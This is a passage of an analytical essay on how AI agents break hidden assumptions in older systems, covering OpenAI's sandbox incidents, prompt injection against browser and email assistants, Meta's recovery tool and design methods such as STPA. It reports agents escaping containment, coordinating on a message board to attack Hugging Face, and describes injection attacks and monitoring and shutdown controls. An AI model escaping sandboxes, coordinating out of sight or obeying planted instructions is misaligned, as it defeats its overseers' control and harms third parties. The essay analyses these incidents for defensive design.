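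Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best outside account of the scale in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three, who work for the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board by the end of 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so more than nine in ten never joined the board. Most of those probably never found it. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

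Communication mattered because one agent's success could help others get out. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 could find a way out unaided. Among 20,000 agents that could not communicate, about 20 would get out. If they could exchange notes, one success might be enough to let every agent that read about it get out too.

Many of these agents were stuck. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the board. The agents kept trying, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack did not improve their results because they had misunderstood the scoring.

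### A configuration error or a changed workload?

The incident can be explained without any new kind of failure. OpenAI let untrusted code reach an internet-connected service and gave many jobs the same login to it. A determined human intruder inside the sandbox would have checked that service early on. Just before it discusses the incident, OpenAI's own *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for action on decades-old security problems, such as insecure software and weak access controls.

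Other companies' cases fit this reading better. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system and blamed a testing company's misconfiguration, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A configuration mistake also left the connection open in the exercise where Claude Mythos 5 struggled with CAPTCHAs. OpenAI's case is less simple, because the company had tested its sandbox and the package software had flaws unknown to its developer. OpenAI chose to rely so heavily on one product, but not knowing about those flaws was hardly a configuration error.

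The other reading is that the design was adequate for ordinary jobs and failed because the jobs had changed. The technical report says that the controls balanced security and usefulness based on OpenAI's "understanding of the threat at the time". The messages are the best evidence for this reading. A human intruder could have left a note in the store in 2024, but no other program would have answered it. The board worked only because many agents, running at once and unable to finish their tasks, looked through the store and could understand what they found. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild", which is some evidence that specialists had not expected it.

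If a single configuration error had been the whole problem, OpenAI's repair in early July should have lasted longer. On 5 and 6 July, the company blocked the weaknesses it knew about and removed the shared login from new jobs, but agents were communicating again by 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed.

The design was reasonable for programs that install a package and then do their work, but it became outdated when OpenAI began running persistent agents in it. Nobody then checked the old assumptions against the new workload, much as nobody tested Ariane 4's software against Ariane 5's flight path. The changed workload is a much better excuse for May than for July. ExploitGym has a model try to break into software, so it was unwise to assume that the model would not look for a way out of the test environment. By July, some of OpenAI's staff had also seen the messages.

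### The August repairs and the September escape

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and rebuilt parts of its research environment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services, and network controls designed so that one compromised job or service could not open access to the internet by itself. The company also extended its automated monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. After the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

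On 20 September, another agent escaped while working on an information-search task. It sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting "a gap in our controls over network restrictions", so misconfiguration is a good explanation this time.

The monitoring worked far better than in July. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Both the network boundary and the shutdown were less reliable than OpenAI had thought. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models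 until 1 October.

### Which assumptions OpenAI now enforces

On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's most advanced models, known as frontier models, would no longer have internet access during training. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the whole arrangement on 18 November.

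| Change | Assumption it replaces | What enforces the condition now |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access during frontier training | The program inside is not looking for a way out | A network boundary around the whole computing cluster, on top of the limits on each job |
| Fewer shared services, with narrower permissions | A shared service carries software and not messages | Removed services cannot carry anything, and the remaining ones should allow less |
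| Stronger sandboxes and virtual machines | Separate runs cannot learn from one another | Barriers around each job, though jobs may still find something they share |
| Continual testing of containment | Barriers that held in an earlier test still hold | Nothing directly, since a test only finds gaps for engineers to close |
| Central halt | Somebody can stop a run in time | The system that runs the models, which cuts off their output |

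The internet rule is the clearest improvement. Previously, some jobs could browse and others could only install packages, so engineers had to get the boundary right for each kind of job. Now they can treat any outside connection from frontier training as a fault. Detecting one alerts the security team and stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The rule still depends on the boundary working, and in September a job that was meant to be offline had internet access.

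OpenAI therefore tests the barriers continually by having teams of its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks. These findings show that the separation of runs, which failed first in May, was still hard to guarantee in October. The tests may also miss gaps that a later, more capable model would find.

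Control Room addresses the failed shutdown. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because it acts where the models run, it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If Control Room itself fails, the output of frontier models in research stops too. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system briefly stores its permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

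The July figures, more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, average roughly one every six seconds. At that rate, agents would exchange about six in 35 seconds and more than 1,400 in two and a half hours. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had already traced the activity to its source and chose not to give the order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing frontier training. That requirement could at least make such a decision harder to take casually.

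The strictest rules cover only research. Before a release, OpenAI's employees try a new model in their ordinary work, where it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. OpenAI tests the model before giving it this access and monitors all its activity afterwards, but relies less on isolation and more on the model behaving as intended.

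## What the cases share and where they differ

A salary spreadsheet on a forgotten SharePoint site and the package store in OpenAI's research network have little in common technically, but each was safe only because people or programs left something alone, and stopped being safe when an AI system didn't.

| Case | What people assumed | What made it true | Who added the AI layer | Does failure take an attacker? | How the failure came to light | Main repair |
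|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agents | Only a person carries information between websites | Little else could read any page and type into another | Users, with products from browser and AI companies | No, but attacks make it worse | Researchers' tests | Approval for transfers, or limits on which sites the agent reaches |
| Office assistants | A message does nothing until someone acts on it | Mail software did not follow instructions in text | The employer | Yes | A private report from researchers | Patches, filters and limits on outgoing connections |
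| Workplace search | Employees won't find files nobody told them about | Finding them took curiosity and effort | The employer | No | Vendors' scans of permissions | Narrower permissions, and hiding sites from search |
| Account recovery | Only the owner can redirect a reset link | Ordinary recovery pages used the address on file | Meta | Yes | Public reports of stolen accounts | Turning off the tool, then checking the address |
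| CAPTCHAs | Software cannot pass the test | No program could solve the puzzles cheaply | Outsiders, and customers who send agents | No | Benchmarks and detector tests | Behaviour scoring, phone checks and signed requests |
| Rate limits and queues | Each account is one person working at human pace | Reading, clicking and writing took time | Customers, crawler operators and people reporting bugs | No | Refused requests and overworked staff | Caps on simultaneous work, and quotas per person |
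| Isolated tests | Separate runs cannot communicate, and none looks for a way out | Ordinary programs took their package and ignored the rest | OpenAI | No outside attacker | Alerts, an outage and Hugging Face's own detection | No internet access in frontier training, and fewer shared services |

Only the email and account-recovery failures needed an attacker. In the other five cases, an honest customer, an employee with a routine question or an agent stuck on its task was enough to cause the failure. A security review that considers only potential attackers would miss most of the cases in the table.

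How soon anyone noticed a problem depended largely on whom it hurt. Curl's maintainers knew about their queue at once because too many requests hurt the operator, while a leak mostly hurts other people. News of the Instagram takeovers first appeared on Reddit, X, Telegram and in security communities, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives 19 June as the date for notifying users, nine weeks after the takeovers began, although *this week in security* reports that some users received password-reset notices in early June.

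Some leaks leave the victim nothing to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. As in EchoLeak, a planted email could make the agent send out data from the inbox. But the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

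Whoever added the layer has the most power to remove it. Meta turned off its support assistant on the day it discovered the takeovers, and OpenAI could pause its own training. curl's maintainers cannot turn off other people's models, so they had to change the rules of their queue.

### What the assumptions rested on

CAPTCHAs relied on software being unable to solve them, and engineers cannot permanently restore that inability. A new puzzle protects a site only until models learn to solve it. Phone checks avoid this problem, but only because they rely on phones costing money instead.

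Limits and queues relied on how fast people worked and how much effort they put in. Engineers can compensate for a faster pace by capping how many requests a server handles at once, whoever sends them. But no setting can make a long, accurate bug report evidence of several days' work again. STOC's compulsory videos require a new kind of effort, but they may become easier to produce too.

Overshared files were private because colleagues did not know about them. Software can protect these files with explicit permissions instead, using old technology. Deciding who should read each file is harder, because it takes people who know what the files are for.

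Browsers and email relied on a person to carry or read information. Engineers can put the person back, as Wang and colleagues do by asking the user to approve transfers, but each approval removes some of the automation the user wanted. According to the University of Washington's account of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study, there was no clear way to solve the problem while keeping the browsers' capabilities. SPIDES has since come closer, but only on websites whose operators label their content.

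Account recovery relied on a check that people thought happened somewhere else. This kind of broken assumption is the easiest to repair, because engineers can write the check and test it. Isolation is only partly this kind of problem. OpenAI can close a path to the internet, but the separation of runs also depended on programs not seeking out each other's notes. In October, OpenAI was still finding communication between isolated tasks in its tests.

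Such failures can need different repairs even when they share a general pattern, though the press sometimes treats them as one. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, correctly argues that four attacks disclosed within about ten days in July had the same underlying pattern, in which a model's mistakes become exploitable once it has accounts, a memory and the power to act. But this pattern is too general to guide a repair. In one of the four, the security firm Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome started certain built-in tasks after a click without checking that a person had clicked, so another browser extension could imitate the user. Verifying the click would fix this flaw but would not stop a model from obeying instructions in an email.

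### Surden's latent structural constraints

Lawyers were describing protections of this kind long before AI agents existed. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) starts from Lawrence Lessig's argument that society regulates behaviour through law, markets, social norms and the physical or technical structure of the world. Surden divides structural limits into explicit ones, such as a fence built to keep people out, and "latent structural constraints", which are obstacles that nobody designed, such as the difficulty of seeing into a closed bag from across the street.

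These costs can function like a legal right. Surden borrows a definition from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that one person's right consists of other people's duty not to do something. If high costs reliably stop people from doing the same thing, the person they protect is in much the same position as someone with a legal right, even though no legislature voted on the protection.

One of Surden's examples is the social security numbers and financial details in paper court files, which anyone could read, but only by searching thousands of pages at the records office. A little arithmetic shows what happens when that cost falls. Let *b* be what a snoop would gain from the information and *c* the cost of getting it. He stays away as long as

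*b* < *c*

A law works through a different cost. It deters him if

*b* < *p* × *F*

where *p* is the chance that he is caught and convicted and *F* is the penalty. Suppose the information is worth $50 to him and two days at the courthouse would cost him $400 of his time. He doesn't go. If the files move online and a search costs him $1, he looks. A law with a $2,000 fine and a 5% chance of conviction would still deter him, because the expected penalty is $100. Without such a law, his last reason to stay away disappeared with the paper.

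This is why Surden expects latent constraints to fail suddenly. While an act is difficult or expensive, almost nobody does it, so legislators see no problem and pass no law. They may not know what is preventing it. Surden therefore warns against reading the absence of a law as a decision to leave people unprotected. The warning also applies to office permissions. A list that lets all staff open the bonus spreadsheet does not prove that anybody decided they should read it.

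Surden's remedy is to work out which practical obstacles a new technology will weaken, identify the unwanted acts those obstacles were preventing, and protect against those acts in some other way before the technology spreads. For example, a legislature could pass a law or require encryption. People who lose a latent protection can also argue for keeping a right they already had, which may be politically easier than asking for a new one.

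His model fits the snoop better than it fits the finance analyst who asked Copilot about pay. The analyst never weighed the effort of finding her colleagues' bonuses, because she wasn't looking for them.

### *Levels of Friction*

In *Levels of Friction* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the same kind of obstacle from the perspective of the person facing it. He ranks activities on a scale from 0 to 6. At level 0 an activity is automatic or the default, at level 1 it is legal and easy, and at level 2 it is available but annoying. The higher levels cover increasingly serious illegality and, at the top, physical impossibility. He argues that current AI mostly moves activities from level 2 to level 1 or 0.

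Mowshowitz considers friction bad by default, but some friction is "load bearing", meaning a system depends on it. A shop can grant refunds generously because asking for one is annoying enough that most people who ask have a good reason. An employer can read every job application if applying takes an evening. When an agent can request a hundred refunds or send a hundred applications, the shop and the employer have to change their rules, even if every one is honest.

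He and Surden agree that a protective constraint usually blocks good acts along with bad ones. Surden compares it to a 65-mile-an-hour speed limit, which also forbids some safe driving at 67. Surden's principle of "least constraint" is to keep preventing only the acts known to be undesirable and to permit the rest.

Surden and Mowshowitz differ most over what should replace a lost obstacle. Surden wants policymakers to name the unwanted act and address it directly. Mowshowitz is often content to keep an activity legal but annoying, and sees no hypocrisy in tolerating something only while it is a nuisance to do. He prefers charging money to wasting people's time, because someone else receives the money, while the time is lost. A LessWrong commenter on his essay objects that a price weighs more on people with less money. This matters for measures such as a deposit on bug reports, which a company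 would hardly notice but a student might not be able to afford.

Surden and Mowshowitz also expect different timing. Surden predicts an abrupt loss of protection, whereas Mowshowitz thinks people can be slow to exploit a missing obstacle, but that the system fails quickly once their habits change. Overshared files fit Surden's prediction, because Copilot can search them from the day an employer turns it on. curl's queue looks more like Mowshowitz's, because it took about a year to reach its worst. Models also improved during that year, though, so we can't tell from curl's numbers whether the queue got worse because habits changed or because the tools got better.

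Neither account explains all seven cases. A person can copy a bank balance into a form on another site in a few seconds, so the separation between websites depended on the person having to choose to do it, rather than on the effort involved. Effort does not explain the Instagram takeovers either, since the missing comparison would have let a stranger in regardless of how much effort he had made. The two accounts are most useful for CAPTCHAs, queues and forgotten files, where an act was always possible but took too much effort.

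### Are these old faults that AI exposed?

The strongest objection to grouping these cases is that AI did not create the faults. Trail of Bits writes that attacks on browser agents "resurface decades-old patterns of vulnerabilities". It compares planted text to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs code in someone else's web page. Misuse of a logged-in agent resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send requests to a site where the visitor is logged in. On this view, companies need engineers who know the history of the web more than they need a theory of implicit invariants.

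An "old" fault can be one that was in the system before AI arrived, or a familiar mistake that someone repeated while adding the AI. One way to tell is to ask whether an auditor who knew nothing about AI would have found the fault the week before the AI was added.

In many companies' SharePoint sites, an auditor would have found thousands of files open to all staff and told the owners to fix the permissions. The objection that the weakness existed before AI is right about those files, although their earlier exposure is hardly a defence when the harm is that they are exposed. The objection is also right about any CAPTCHA that an ordinary script could already solve.

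The missing address check at Instagram was a familiar mistake, but Meta has not said whether the faulty code was older than the assistant. Account theft was a problem before the assistant existed. The National Association of Attorneys General's *A bipartisan coalition of 41 attorneys general call on Meta* calls takeovers "not a new phenomenon", and New York's attorney general received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019.

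The auditor would have found much less to report in browsers, because the same-origin policy did what its designers intended. Some extensions worked across sites, but Lee and colleagues explain that most did not need continuous access to several sites, whereas an agent needs that access to read a page in one tab and send an email from another. Roesner told the University of Washington that agentic browsers were "a big step back" after 30 years of building up the policy, which suggests that the fault is new.

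Email was also adequate in this respect, since a mail server that stores a stranger's message isn't defective just because a model might later obey it. The gaps in Copilot's link filter and list of trusted domains were familiar mistakes, but Microsoft made them in the new AI layer. The calendar service's limit was generous for people, and curl's security team was keeping up with its reports.

The auditor would probably have objected to the shared login in OpenAI's sandbox, but she would have had little reason to worry about programs leaving each other messages.

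David C thinks it is dangerous to assume, as the objection implies, that old remedies will work against prompt injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. After a decade of breaches, developers adopted safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. The cure was to keep commands separate from data, which a language model cannot do, so prompt injection may not fade in the same way. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk from a model.

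Experience with older systems still helps limit the damage, as in Trail of Bits' rule for browser agents. The web's history therefore offers better guidance on where to put boundaries around a model than on how to fix its weakness.

### Inconveniences that protected the wrong people

Not every obstacle that disappears is a lost safeguard, though seven cases like these may suggest it. The difficulty of writing well is a good counterexample, although it did limit the volume of writing. Schneier and Sanders recall in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions in 2023 because AI had generated so many of them. The magazine later reopened submissions, saying it could separate human stories from machine-written ones well enough.

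But the same difficulty kept out people with something worth saying. Many scientists whose first language is not English had to pay for help with their papers, and better-funded researchers could afford more of it. Schneier and Sanders are glad that AI now offers this help to everyone. They give no measurements, but a journal would probably gain little by treating awkward English as a sign of weak research.

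Some obstacles mainly protected companies from losing customers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that banks and suppliers of payroll software kept customers partly because switching was difficult. It expects agents to handle the whole move, including testing the new system alongside the old one, so that suppliers would have to keep customers by being useful. This is a forecast, but few customers would object to easier switching.

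Slow account recovery is harder to judge because it hindered both thieves and owners. In NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), the owner of a blocked business account describes investing "my life, time, money and soul" in it and getting no answer from Meta. Only owners who have lost access to their old mailbox need to wait, so bringing back long delays for everyone would be a poor fix.

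Letters to legislators need similar care. A citizen can use AI to describe a problem clearly, and a lobbyist can use it to write hundreds of letters in the names of people who do not exist. Schneier and Sanders want to keep the first use and prevent the second. If a legislator's office could make writing difficult again, that would discourage the citizen more than the lobbyist, who can afford to hire writers. Checking that each letter comes from a real constituent would target the fraud itself, but the office would have to do so without discouraging honest people.

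## How designers can list their assumptions before deploying an agent

Surden's remedy for a lost obstacle starts with identifying which obstacles a new technology will weaken. To do this before connecting an agent to an older system, a designer needs a list of what the system relies on, and few systems come with one. Military planners and safety engineers developed ways to write such lists long before today's AI agents, and programmers have tools that can draft part of one.

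### Assumption-based planning

RAND, a US research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army in the years around 1990, as the end of the Cold War was upsetting the Army's long-range plans. Planners who use it don't try to predict the future. They take an existing plan and look for the beliefs that would ruin it if they turned out to be wrong. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the five steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio:

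1. List the plan's assumptions. The guest is free on Friday, the patio has a table, the evening will be warm and the car will start.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable. On a first date, the guest's availability is both. For a spouse's birthday it is fairly safe.
3. Choose signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain that morning.
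4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as reserving the table or having an unreliable car repaired.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour in advance whether their car will be free.

The planner may also assume, without thinking about it, that the guest likes seafood. Once somebody notices this assumption, they can check it by asking the guest one question.

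Assumptions are hard to notice. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that planners can find them by asking, for each choice in a plan, what the world would have to be like for that choice to be right. Dewar and his colleagues applied this method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine and found 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. The report lists nine as examples, of which they thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. One of these was that American long-range weapons would still be effective.

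In an exercise about the Army's future, 16 experts imagined waking up after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did, and the questions showed which changes the experts thought plausible. A team about to deploy an agent could similarly ask the people who run the old system what they would want to know if they woke up to find that half its users were software.

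The method works best on a written plan when the people who wrote it can still answer questions. Dewar and colleagues find current operations harder to analyse because they often mix old plans with improvised adjustments. Many of the systems that companies now connect agents to are the same kind of mixture, and few companies have a document explaining, for example, why every employee can open the shared drive.

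Good signposts are also hard to find. Dewar and colleagues want each signpost to be unambiguous and difficult to fake. A sudden burst of requests meets neither requirement as a sign of a stolen account, because a customer's own assistant can cause a burst and a thief can avoid one by sending requests slowly.

### STPA and leading indicators

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, studies accidents in which every part may have worked as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks removed them. No component had failed, but the device's designers had assumed that a parked car moves only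 when someone is stealing it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such problems in advance. It has four steps, which a company might apply to an office assistant that can send email:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them. Here, the loss is a confidential file reaching an outsider.
2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. The employee instructs the assistant, the assistant operates the mail program, and an administrator sets the permissions.
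3. Take each action and ask when it would be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, present when it should not be, badly timed, or too short or too long. The assistant might send an email before the employee has approved it.
4. Work out how that could happen. The assistant might treat a sentence in an incoming email as the employee's request.

The last step reveals an assumption that the assistant can tell whose instructions it is following. An analyst who asked only which parts might break would probably miss this assumption, because the assistant and the mail program would both be working.

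STPA can still miss anything the analysts leave out of the diagram. The designers of the anti-theft device would have found their problem only if someone had thought of ferries. Similarly, a company that includes its own assistant in the diagram may forget the agents that customers and strangers use.

After the analysis, somebody has to check that the assumptions stay true. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) adapts Dewar's method for this purpose. A leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption behind a system's safety is weakening. For each indicator, the designers record the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it has failed.

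Leveson's main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. While taking part in its certification, she recorded assumptions such as these:

- Commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two of them can approach each other at up to 1,200.
- Traffic may reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 and will not exceed that for 20 years.
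- Every aircraft has a working transponder, the radio device that TCAS listens for.
- An approaching aircraft will not make a sudden manoeuvre that defeats the escape.

TCAS assumes that other aircraft have working transponders. It does not display an aircraft without one, so a pilot would see nothing wrong if that assumption failed. Leveson points out that unmanned aircraft could break the last assumption. The traffic figure even has an expiry date, and few of the assumptions in the seven AI cases had anything similar.

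The calendar service with a limit of 60 requests a minute could have used such a record. It would have listed the assumption that each account is one person working by hand, a weekly check of what share of accounts reach the limit, and a plan to cap simultaneous requests instead if that share rose sharply. The engineers would then have decided what to do before customers' assistants started failing.

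Leveson asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She advises against estimating how likely it is to fail, because numerical estimates have often been badly wrong. The estimate for one type of battery failure on the Boeing 787 was one in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Designers of AI systems have even less history to work from, since a new model has no long record of use in an old office system. The drawback of Leveson's approach is a longer list, because plausible failures stay on it even when they are rare.

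### Inferring invariants from past behaviour

Programmers can use software to suggest invariants. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that records the values a program computes as it runs and checks them against 75 kinds of pattern, such as a number staying within a range or a list staying sorted. Daikon discards any pattern that a run violates or that could easily have held by chance, and reports the rest as likely invariants.

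One example is a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first to come out. Daikon reported that the position of the top item always stayed within the space available, which the program needs in order to work. It also reported that no stored item was ever "null", the programming term for an empty reference. The program did not require this, and it was true only because the tests had never tried to store a null.

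Logs from an office or a website would raise the same problem. Suppose an analyst ran a similar tool on several years of records from a site and got these results:

- No account ever made more than 40 requests a minute.
- Every password reset link went to an address already on the account.
- Nobody ever requested a reset in more than 200 words.

All three could be true, but nobody can tell from the log which of them kept anyone safe. The limit on pace may have protected the server, or the server may have had enough spare capacity without it. The length of the requests probably never mattered. The tool only lists candidates, so someone who understands the system has to decide which ones mattered.

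People are not very good at sorting such lists. In two experiments reported in *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues asked 30 computer science students to judge whether invariants that Daikon had produced for three small programs were correct. The students misjudged an average of 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect invariants, depending on the program and group, and also rejected many correct ones. Neither grades nor years of experience explained who did well. Engineers who had maintained a program for years would probably do better, but they may have left the company.

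The students also had an easier task than a designer would, because the researchers removed every precondition (a condition on what a program receives). They did so because a tester cannot know what the programmers intended. Many implicit invariants are preconditions. For example, account recovery was safe as long as the address came from the owner, and email was safe as long as nobody would obey a message automatically.

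Inference also misses whatever the records leave out. SharePoint could record that three managers opened the bonus spreadsheet, but not that the rest of the staff never thought to look for it.

Still, inferred invariants can help when someone changes a system. In earlier experiments, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) found that these invariants helped with changing a C program that had no written ones. Their paper, *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*, describes the technique as accurate and useful "at least for small programs". Other researchers have compared a program's new runs with its inferred invariants to find bugs. A company could do the same with an agent by recording what held for years before deployment and checking what stops holding afterwards. This would not show which changes are dangerous, but it would produce a much shorter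 list to examine.

### The Instagram recovery tool in retrospect

Meta planned for locked-out owners to ask its support assistant for help and get back into their accounts within seconds. The table lists assumptions that plan might have rested on, reconstructed from public reports using Dewar's steps, with a signpost and an enforced control for each.

| Assumption | Did the assistant affect it? | Signpost | Enforced control |
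|---|---|---|---|
| A reset link goes only to an address already on the account | Yes, because users could name an address in the conversation | Any link sent to an address that was not on the account a week earlier | The reset function accepts only a username and looks up the address itself |
| Only the owner can add an address | Yes, if the assistant could add one, as Krebs on Security reported | More resets soon after a change of address | A new address cannot receive reset links for several days |
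| Something has checked the user's identity before the recovery code runs | Yes, because the assistant became a new route to that code | A reset with no matching identity check on record | The recovery code refuses any request without recent proof from a separate check |
| Recovery is slow enough for an owner to object | Yes, because Meta promised responses within seconds | Complaints about resets that the owner did not request | A warning to the old address, and a delay whenever the destination is new |
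| Taking over many accounts takes a lot of work | Yes, because the assistant could serve many people at once | One device or network asking about many accounts | A cap on resets for each device and network |
| Whoever controls the mailbox on file is the owner | No, since this was already a weakness | Thefts in which the link went to the correct address | A second proof at login |
| A new password alone cannot open an account with two-factor authentication | Apparently not | A login to a protected account without the second proof | The assistant has no function that can turn off two-factor authentication |

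The system relies on all seven assumptions, but the assistant made only the first five more vulnerable. A designer could have identified most of those five without knowing how the attack would work. Each concerns something that a user could now supply or skip in a conversation. Previously, the recovery page got it from Meta's records, or it required time and effort.

The first indicator is unusually clear because the normal count should have been close to zero. It uses last week's records so that it also detects an address the assistant has just added.

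The 20,225 potential victims over 45 days average about 450 a day. If the takeovers had been spread evenly, checking the first signpost daily might have limited the damage to one or two days' worth. They were probably uneven, since instructions began spreading on the last day, but a slow start would have made an early check more valuable.

The enforced controls are shaping actions in Dewar's terms. Meta also needed a hedge in case those controls failed, and it had one because it could switch off the tool. An easy way for owners to freeze a stolen account would have been another hedge.

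This analysis relies a good deal on hindsight. Knowing what failed makes it easy to pick the recovery tool out of all the products Meta was changing and to put the address check at the top of the list. Before the launch, the address check might have been row 30 of 60. An analyst in March could also only have hoped that two-factor authentication would hold, as it did.

Meta already knew the most important assumption, so listing it would have helped only if someone had then tested it. Its engineers had meant the system to refuse unfamiliar addresses, and they might have written "the recovery code checks this" in the last column and moved on. It would have been easy to test this by asking the assistant to send a link for a test account to an address not connected to that account. A list is a good way to make sure that somebody is responsible for running such a test.

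### What current guidance asks of designers

Most guidance for deploying agents concentrates on the agent. For example, David C advises in a piece for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that designers use non-AI safeguards to limit what a model can do. In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of web security risks, issued a list of ten risks for AI agents, such as an attacker changing an agent's goal or an agent misusing its tools and privileges. A designer who works through those risks may discover some assumptions about the older system, but the list starts from what can go wrong with the agent.

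The US standards agency NIST comes closer in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. The framework asks organisations to document the setting in which they will use an AI system, and their assumptions about its purposes, uses and risks. A careful team could include the older system's assumptions there, but a team could also describe the assistant thoroughly without mentioning that the salary files are private only because nobody looks for them.

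*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a Microsoft-funded paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, names some of the assumptions behind existing governance: human users, separate transactions and fairly static software. It recommends recording who authorised an agent and what it did across different systems, and treating the agent's authority as something a company can withdraw as the agent's behaviour changes. These assumptions are about the internet as a whole, so each company would still have to work out which of its own systems depend on them.

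Operating systems have long had to run untrusted programs, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from them to AI agents. It treats the language model as an untrusted user. The software that runs the model corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what each program may do. The agent's tools correspond to system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel.

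Designers can draw a ready-made set of questions from operating systems, which already separate programs' memory and privileges. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar products. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, much as if every program on a computer shared one memory. They also enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as the part that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that part would face no further barrier. The agents had written security instructions, but only the model applied them, and later text could override them.

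The researchers conclude that established techniques can fix many of these weaknesses, though some things agents do remain insecure by design. These techniques protect the computer and whatever the agent can reach from it. They would not reveal that the agent has permission to open a file that colleagues left unread only because they weren't curious enough to open it.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes putting the controls in a separate program beside each agent. The program intercepts everything the agent tries to do, then allows it, removes sensitive parts, refuses it or asks the user. An agent has no access by default and receives narrow permissions for each task. Fixed rules handle the clear cases. The program may consult a model when the decision depends on context, such as whether medical details that belong in a health app should reach a restaurant's booking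 service. Nobody knows yet how well the proposal would work in an office.

Somebody also has to write the fixed rules, which requires knowing what the older system needs protection from. None of this guidance requires a company to list the older system's assumptions. A company could follow all of it and produce a much safer agent, but still learn about some of those assumptions only when they failed.

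### Do such lists prevent accidents?

The evidence that these methods find hidden assumptions is fairly good. There is much less evidence that finding them prevents accidents.

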